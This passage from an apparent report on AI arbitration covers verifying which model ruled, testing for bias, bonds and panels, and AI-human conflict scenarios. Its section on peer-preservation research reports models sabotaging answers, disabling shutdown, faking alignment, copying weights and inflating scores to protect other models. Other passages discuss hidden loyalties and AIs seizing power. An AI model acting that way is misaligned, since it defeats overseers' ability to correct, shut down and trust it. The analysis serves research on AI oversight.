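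Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. It proves about 110 tokens a second on one chip, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds without seeing the weights. The second system, described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights, which cost 6.4 cents. A request of 16,384 tokens, roughly 12,000 words, took 398 seconds, or about 28 cents at the same rate, which is affordable even in a $60 dispute.

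By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows a given stretch of text. Even if that token is the verdict, an operator could write slanted reasoning itself and have the model add only the last word. FlashProve can also check every token, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole answer, but its proofs leak information about the weights, so it suits only open models. It also has to run a simplified version of the model, which picked a different next token from the original about one time in seven. An auditor therefore has to test the simplified version, because it makes the rulings.

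| Method | Extra computing cost | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | 1–8% | Chip makers and whoever guards the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | 41–50 times the normal time for Sable, about 70–95 times for FlashProve | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Running the case again elsewhere | One more run for each checker | At least one honest checker |
| Statistical fingerprints of the model's activity | Low | That a small deviation would show up |

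*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares these approaches and notes that rerunning a case works only if different machines give exactly the same result, which ordinary AI software does not guarantee.

Even with the right model, an operator can cheat by running it repeatedly. If random variation makes the model rule for the company in one run out of ten, an operator that runs it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one such ruling. It can then publish that ruling with a valid proof and discard the rest. Sable prevents this by deriving the model's random choices from a number that the customer supplies. FlashProve does not check the random choices.

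The main benefit of these methods is that people who test models could confirm that the model they tested is the one in use (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The methods don't show that the ruling is fair, because a model with a hidden loyalty to the card company would produce a valid proof for every biased ruling.

### Who picks the model

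Wolters Kluwer's article proposes panels, lists of approved models, and a right to challenge a model with a known leaning, so that a company cannot just pick the model that suits it.

Models from different makers often make the same errors, but a panel of them can still limit what one corrupted member can do. Suppose a model that always sides with Lemon joins ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a panel. Alone, it would give Lemon all 99 cases. On the panel, it would decide only the close cases, where the other two disagree. There were 11 to 17 of these. The panel would prevent the most absurd rulings, but at most three customers could win, because each would need both other votes and ChatGPT ruled for only three.

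Drawing the AI judge at random makes it harder for a company to choose its judge or practice its arguments on it beforehand. The draw should happen after both sides have filed, and nobody with an interest in the case should control it. Kleros already draws human jurors this way, and GenLayer draws the computers that run its models. But a draw from a biased list of models still produces a biased judge, so whoever writes the list gains the power to choose the model.

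Letting each side strike a model can leave uninformed customers worse off than a random draw, even though both sides have the same right. Suppose five approved models would rule for customers in 3%, 6%, 9%, 12% and 15% of cases. A random draw gives customers an average of 9%. If each side may strike one model before the draw, the company strikes the 15% model. A well-informed customer strikes the 3% model, which keeps the average at 9%. A customer who knows nothing about the models strikes one of the remaining four at random, and the average falls to 7.5%. Over 10,000 disputes, such customers would win 150 fewer cases than under a simple random draw.

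Egan and colleagues found this kind of imbalance among human arbitrators in American investor disputes. Publishing every model's rulings on a common set of old cases would narrow the knowledge gap, and a consumer group could use the strikes for customers.

### A worked swap test

A swap test changes something that should not matter, such as a party's name, and measures how often the ruling changes. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on invented decisions in ten fields, including law, lending and insurance. Swapping names changed 2.2% of decisions, rewording the facts changed 5.0%, and changing the prestige of a source changed 5.8%. But about 5% of decisions changed in control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. The averages are therefore weak evidence of bias, although in finance the prestige of a source changed 22.6% of recommendations.

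An auditor who wants to know whether a model favours the card company needs the same kind of control:

1. Take 1,000 closed disputes and have the model decide each one with the company's real name.
2. Replace the name with an invented one throughout the file, and have the model decide again.
3. As a control, restore the real name, change some punctuation, and have the model decide a third time.
4. Count the rulings that changed, and in which direction.

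Suppose these are the results:

| Change to the file | Rulings that changed | Company won only before the change | Company won only after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| Company's name | 60 | 45 | 15 |

Of the 60 rulings that changed, 45 favoured the company and 15 went against it. If the name made no difference, the changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this far in the company's favour would occur in fewer than one test in 10,000. The company wins a net 30 more cases per 1,000 under its real name, so in 100,000 disputes a year, about 3,000 more customers would lose than if they had faced an unknown company. An operator could still call the model unbiased by reporting only how many rulings changed, because the totals are close, at 6% against 5%.

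*LLMs on Trial* (2025) builds its tests from real judicial documents. It measures bias and inaccuracy separately because a model can make equally large errors for men and women while being too harsh on one group and too lenient on the other.

The test does not detect a bias in favor of companies in general, because it only replaces a real company's name with an invented one. A model that makes every customer prove she did not authorize a charge would treat both names alike and pass. To find that bias, the auditor needs cases with known answers, or a lawyer who reads the model's reasons and checks which side had to prove what.

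Basu and Chakraborty also tried a remedy in which the model only extracts the facts and a short program applies a fixed rule to them. This cut one model's rate of changed decisions from 5.5% to zero but raised GPT-5.2's from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. A customer can also read the program and see where it puts the burden of proof, although a readable rule can still be a bad one, as Robodebt showed.

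### Two AI advocates before a human judge

A person who can't evaluate an AI's ruling on their own may judge it better after hearing two AI advocates argue opposite sides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on obscure developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true statement and a false one, with three short turns for each side, and people with no expertise chose between them.

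Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The improvement apparently came from having an opponent. This matters for the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator because its human arbitrator reads one recommendation from one model.

Still, 57.6% is a poor score on a question with two possible answers. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the researchers combined participants' votes and gave confident people more weight. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total. An arbitration body could send a case to a second judge whenever the first is unsure.

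AI judges gained much less from debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from 85% to 79% (a drop that may be due to chance), and Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of models, instructing some members to start from a false belief. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% by discussing the case. Enlarging a panel from three members to seven made no significant difference by itself.

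Debate might work better for legal disputes than for science quizzes. Carro and colleagues note that earlier experiments found clearer benefits from debate when the advocates could quote from a text that the judge had not read. An arbitrator facing thousands of pages about a leaking roof is in much the same position.

But the two advocates may not argue equally well. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. A model that thinks customers should bear the burden of proof may argue the customer's side badly, and one with a hidden loyalty could leave out her best point. The customer should therefore be able to choose her own advocate, preferably from a different developer. She also needs an AI advocate whenever the company has one, because AI can be more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert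 humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's views on British policy 5.6 points further, on a 100-point scale, than laypeople picked for their persuasiveness did.

### Limiting what a bad ruling can cost

Delays, caps and insurance don't make rulings better. They reduce the harm when every other safeguard has failed.

A delay helps only if somebody finds the problem before the delay ends. If an auditor runs swap tests on the last day of each month and the escrow holds money for two weeks, it has already released the money from roughly the first half of the month. The operator needs either a longer delay or more frequent tests.

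A cap on the value of each case stops a corrupted model from giving away a million dollars in one ruling, but it does little against a small bias repeated many times. With a cap of $60, the 3,000 extra losses in the swap test could still cost customers $180,000 a year. An escrow contract can also cap the total it pays out in a day. This limits how much an intruder can take, but honest users would have to wait whenever legitimate payments reached the cap.

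Insurance spreads the loss and adds a party with a reason to investigate. An insurer sees claims from thousands of customers, so it may notice similarities that a customer with only one ruling can't see. But an insurer pays only for mistakes that somebody can prove. Insurers also prefer losses that are unrelated to one another, and a fault in one popular model could produce claims against every operator that uses it.

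### How large a bond has to be

A bond is money that the operator deposits and loses if somebody proves that it cheated. Suppose cheating gains the operator G, an investigator catches it with probability p, and it then forfeits both the gain and the bond B. Cheating pays on average if (1 − p)G is greater than pB. To deter it, the bond must therefore be at least

B = G(1 − p) ÷ p.

At p = 10%, a $1,000 gain requires a bond of $9,000. The required bond falls to $1,000 at 50% and rises to $99,000 at 1%. If nobody can recover the gain, the minimum bond is G ÷ p, or $10,000 at p = 10%.

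Repeated cheating can require a much larger bond. Suppose one hidden sentence in the instructions tilts 1,000 rulings and earns the operator $60 each time. If the chance that anyone ever finds the sentence is still 10%, G is $60,000 and the bond must be $540,000. If each tilted ruling instead carried a separate 10% risk of exposure, someone would almost certainly discover the scheme, and a small bond would be enough. An AI enforcer is closer to the first case, because its rulings share one cause and each can look reasonable alone.

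A bond deters whoever stands to lose the money. It gives an operator a reason to refuse bribes, guard its servers and pay for audits. It does not deter a model that acquired a loyalty in training, because the model loses nothing when the operator forfeits the bond. The developer loses nothing either, unless it has posted its own bond. If the operator cannot detect the loyalty, it can only switch models or charge more, and the bond becomes a fund for compensating victims.

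Someone independent of both the operator and the model also has to decide when the operator forfeits the bond. In practice, that probably means a human court. Kleros and UMA avoid this problem by penalizing disagreement with the majority, which is easier to establish than cheating.

### The right to go elsewhere

Exit means a party can choose another forum or take the case to a human court. It is the only safeguard that requires no knowledge of what went wrong, since a party who doesn't trust the enforcer can leave.

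Only the customer should have this right, though, or companies will walk away as traders did on the European Union's platform. The company agrees in advance to accept the AI's ruling, while the customer can reject it and ask for a human decision, much as she can under Argentina's ombudsman scheme. This gives a customer with a weak claim two chances to win. A modest fee, refunded if the human rules for her, would discourage the weakest claims, though any fee also discourages some good ones.

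Take-it-or-leave-it contracts can remove this protection before the customer knows she needs it, as they did for the debtors at the National Arbitration Forum. Some American consumer contracts let customers opt out of arbitration within about 30 days of signing, which is little use to someone whose dispute begins in the second year. Others let customers sue in small claims court, but a day in court may cost her more than the $60 at stake. She could also cancel the card, but that won't help if every rival names the same model as arbitrator.

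Even if the law kept such contracts from removing the right, it would protect only people who suspect that something is wrong.

### Which safeguards cover one another's gaps

Some combinations are much stronger than their parts, because one safeguard supplies what another has to assume.

| Threat | First safeguard | What it misses | What can cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator runs a different model | Proof of execution | Bias in the agreed model | Swap tests on that model |
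| Model favours a company by name | Swap tests | A loyalty that appears only in rare cases | Caps, and a panel from several developers |
| Company picks a friendly model | Random draw | A list that leans toward companies | One-way exit to a human |
| Operator takes a bribe | Bond | Cheating that nobody detects | Independent tests and a delay |

Swap tests and proof of execution should be used together. Without proof of execution, a swap test might examine an honest model while a different one decides the real cases. The swap test is needed too, because proof of execution might certify a biased model. Independent testing also reduces the bond required. If it raises the chance of catching a $1,000 fraud from 10% to 50%, the required bond falls from $9,000 to $1,000.

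Adding a safeguard helps little if it misses the same errors as the others. A panel of models and a swap test can both fail to reveal a bias toward companies that all the models share. A human judge could notice the bias, especially if an AI advocate pointed out who had to prove what, but only if she hears some of the cases. She will hear some if customers can reject rulings and have her decide instead. The operator should also send her a random sample of the rulings that nobody rejected, since customers who don't know they were wronged won't ask for her.

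For $60 card disputes, it would be sensible to combine a fixed model with proof of execution, regular swap tests by an outsider, and a one-way right to a human decision. A $40,000 roof dispute is large enough to justify paying for a human judge from the start, with an AI advocate for each side. An irreversible escrow needs the delay and the caps most, because proof that a model was biased won't bring the money back.

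## Who would enforce bargains between people and far more capable AIs?

The right to take a case to a human judge is of little use if the judge can't follow the evidence. Suppose some decades from now a woman leases a field to an AI agent for $20,000 a year, and the agent runs a data centre there. (Today's law would not let the agent own property or make an enforceable contract.) In the seventh year it stops paying. If it has no excuse, a human judge can read the lease and a bank statement and order it to pay. But the agent claims that the ground has shifted, which would excuse it under the lease, and files 40,000 pages of sensor readings. The judge can't tell whether the readings prove this, or even whether they are genuine.

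A human court may also be too slow. British Columbia's tribunal takes months to resolve an average dispute, and an AI agent could move its money in seconds. An AI court could read the file and rule the same day, but the landowner couldn't check its reasoning any better than the judge could check the sensor readings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar problem for government in general, where AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without the help of more AI.

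No such court exists, so the arguments about it rest on theory, history and a few experiments with recent models.

### Why AIs might want a fair court

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs would have a reason to keep the peace with people if they could make contracts, own property and sue. Under present law, a company can delete an AI whose goals differ from its own. A capable AI therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

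A contract not to fight would be useless, because no court would be left to hear the complaint if the AIs broke it and won. But a court can enforce ordinary commercial contracts, such as leases. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side earns 3 from every completed trade, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Mutual attack is also a stable outcome in the model, if each side expects the other to attack. Legal rights for AIs would help by signalling that people intend to trade.

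Such bargains require a "neutral third party" to make defaulters pay, and Salib and Goldstein expect ordinary courts to do it. One can also use their payoffs to work out how neutral the court has to be. Without a court, a party that takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, and the other gets 0. If a court makes the defaulter pay, both get 2, because lawsuits are expensive. If the court makes a defaulting AI pay only some of the time, the AI gets between 2 and 5 on average.

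| Chance that the court makes the AI pay | AI's average gain from defaulting (paying gives 3) | Landowner's average gain if the AI defaults (not leasing gives 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.8 | AI pays |
| 60% | 3.2 | 1.2 | AI defaults, but she still leases |
| 40% | 3.8 | 0.8 | She stops leasing |

In the middle row, the court is bad enough for the AI to default every time but just good enough for the landowner to keep leasing. Trade continues, and the AIs earn more than they would under a fair court, so they would have a reason to keep the peace but not to improve the court.

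People might have less reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades worth x each adds up to

x ÷ d.

With 3 per trade, this exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With the 1.2 that people get from the unfair court, d has to be below 0.024%. If d is between those two rates, the unfair court makes attacking better for people than trading, so it could cause the war that trade was supposed to prevent.

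That threat protects people only if they have a chance of winning. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from fighting and would accept any peaceful split that gives it more. If people's chance of winning fell to 5%, they would expect only 4% from a war and the AIs would expect 76%. Any split that gave people between 4% and 24% would then keep the peace. By this argument, peace may still hold as AIs become more capable, but the landowner can count on less and less rent.

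Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because one that was better than people at everything could still gain from trading with them. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, since she could bill $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that is short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers.

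The landowner is in a weaker position than those workers. They can stop work if the AI doesn't pay, but she needs someone to evict the agent to get her field back. A person who rents out computing power is better off than the landowner if she can switch off the machines herself. The agent needs the landowner's field but not the landowner. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy were the AIs' main constraint, the AIs would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

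### A court that doesn't need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and they can refuse. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Courts depend on people too, since human judges and police use discretion when they apply the law.

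Suppose AIs bring 99 of every 100 cases to the court that hears the landowner's claim. They pay nearly all its fees, their sensors produce most of its evidence, and AI engineers train the models that will replace its judges. The fees could bias the court toward AIs, a familiar problem with repeat players. The evidence may matter more, because even a perfectly loyal judge will rule for the agent if the only readings come from the agent's own sensors. The landowner needs an instrument in the field that the agent doesn't control. The choice of successors could do the most lasting harm. If the engineers keep whichever version satisfies most of the court's users, who are nearly all AIs, the court could gradually come to favor AIs over people without anyone taking a bribe.

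The best reason for such a court to rule for her is that AIs also need a reliable court for their own deals, and cheating one group can frighten others. Salib and Goldstein quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to those merchants couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The Inquisition carried on for generations despite the damage to trade.

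AIs might also find it easier than those foreign lenders did to tell who was at risk. If the court cheated only people, an AI that had lent money to another AI would have little to fear. But an AI that had lent money to the landowner would lose if she couldn't collect her rent, so owing money to a few AIs might make her safer.

American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote, which is evidence that a court can treat people fairly when they have no political power over it. Salib and Goldstein use this example to suggest that AIs could have secure contracts without a vote. In a court run by AIs, people would be in the same position as the foreigners. The comparison is encouraging as long as people bring valuable trade, but much less so in the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear, where almost all activity serves AI operations and the court would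 lose little if people stopped using it.

The AIs might not need the court much either. In *Order Without Law*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours who often deal with one another can settle disputes through reputation and informal rules. Salib and Goldstein reply that an economy full of AIs would be too large and impersonal for that. This is plausible for AIs that are strangers to one another, but copies of one model might trade with each other constantly and trust each other without a judge. They would then lose little if the court had a bad reputation.

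Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides toward disaster with hardly any opposition. He notes that all the feedback in their account makes matters worse, while real societies also react against changes they dislike. Landowners who kept losing cases could refuse to sign new leases or campaign for human judges. They might do so even if the court were fair, just as enough customers who believe a false rumour can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money.

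The objection is a good one while people still hold important posts. Opponents eventually stopped the automated enforcers in Australia and Michigan, but they had human judges, auditors and officials to turn to. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest less effective. If they are right, the landowners have to act early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes the danger as growing dependence on AI combined with the loss of practical ways to contest or replace it.

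### Do AI models side with other AIs?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect other models, although nobody had given them that goal. Models deliberately put errors into their answers, changed system settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to share their developers' aims, and copied model weights to another location.

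Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists another tactic, in which a model inflates another model's score to save it from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. This is the closest of these behaviours to a biased ruling, because the model is supposed to assess the other one honestly.

The cause is unclear. According to Fortune (2026), the models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, learned from human writing. The researchers also suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The explanation matters to the landowner because a model reluctant to harm anyone might take her lost income into account as well as the harm to the agent, while one motivated only by solidarity with AIs would not.

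These experiments are weak evidence about how a judge would handle unpaid rent, because they put another model's survival at stake instead of its money. They suggest that the remedy matters, since shutting the agent down for not paying would create a situation much like the experiments, while taking $20,000 from a deposit would not. The lease could therefore require the agent to deposit a year's rent at the start, so that the judge never has to choose between getting the landowner paid and keeping the agent running.

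The court could also favour the agent unintentionally. Models tend to prefer AI-written text, so the agent's filings might have an advantage over a letter the landowner wrote herself. If the judge and the agent were copies of the same model, they might misread the sensor data in the same way. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have a reason to keep the peace. The same concern applies if one of those copies is the judge.

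### A constitution that AI enforces

People could try to build a judge that rules fairly whether or not fairness pays. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), the authors argue that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person would make it possible to enforce a fixed set of rules for millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Applied to the landowner's lease, their method would work roughly like this:

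1. The founders teach an AI judge what the constitution means, including how it applies to many difficult cases. They store copies in different places, with error correction so that the files don't change.
2. When a hard case arises, the court starts several fresh copies of the original judge, which have had no chance to pick up new values since the founding.
3. Each copy receives a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order.
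4. The copies compare their conclusions. If the answer depends on which argument came first, the court knows that something is wrong.

The third step is a sensible precaution, since current models' rulings can depend on which party comes first. A majority vote among the copies would remove random errors, but not errors they had all inherited from the original judge. If that judge always wrongly made landowners prove that the ground had not shifted, the copies would do the same, and the vote would not correct the mistake.

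Finnveden and colleagues are less confident that such an institution could give an AI the right goals than that it could store them. They think giving an AI the right goals may be easier for the institution than for an AI company, because the institution's AI needs only about human ability and can be slow and expensive. The institution could accept these limits because it would be powerful enough to prevent the use of unaligned AIs. But then the landowner's tenant could not be a far more capable AI with goals of its own. If the institution did allow such tenants, its judge would face the same 40,000 pages as the human judge, from a party much cleverer than itself.

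Salib and Goldstein point out that neither people nor AIs can credibly promise not to capture the courts. Contracts can't solve this problem, but a powerful enough enforcer would. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, and give them the military power to enforce it. Nobody could then capture or overrule the court by force, so the founders would have to get the design right before they handed over that power.

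The danger might also come from the founders. Finnveden and colleagues list two goals, among others, that the same methods could preserve: making decisions democratically and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. If a few founders gave the judge the second goal while claiming it had the first, the landowner would lose whenever she sued an agent that worked for them. No inspection available today could rule out such a hidden loyalty, and restarting the original judge would restore it each time.

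A fixed constitution can still allow some changes. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. People could then vote to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that circumstances have changed. They would also need to prevent the court from becoming too cautious. An institution that tried to prevent any change in its values could stop its AIs from hearing arguments that might unsettle them, possibly including the landowner's best argument.
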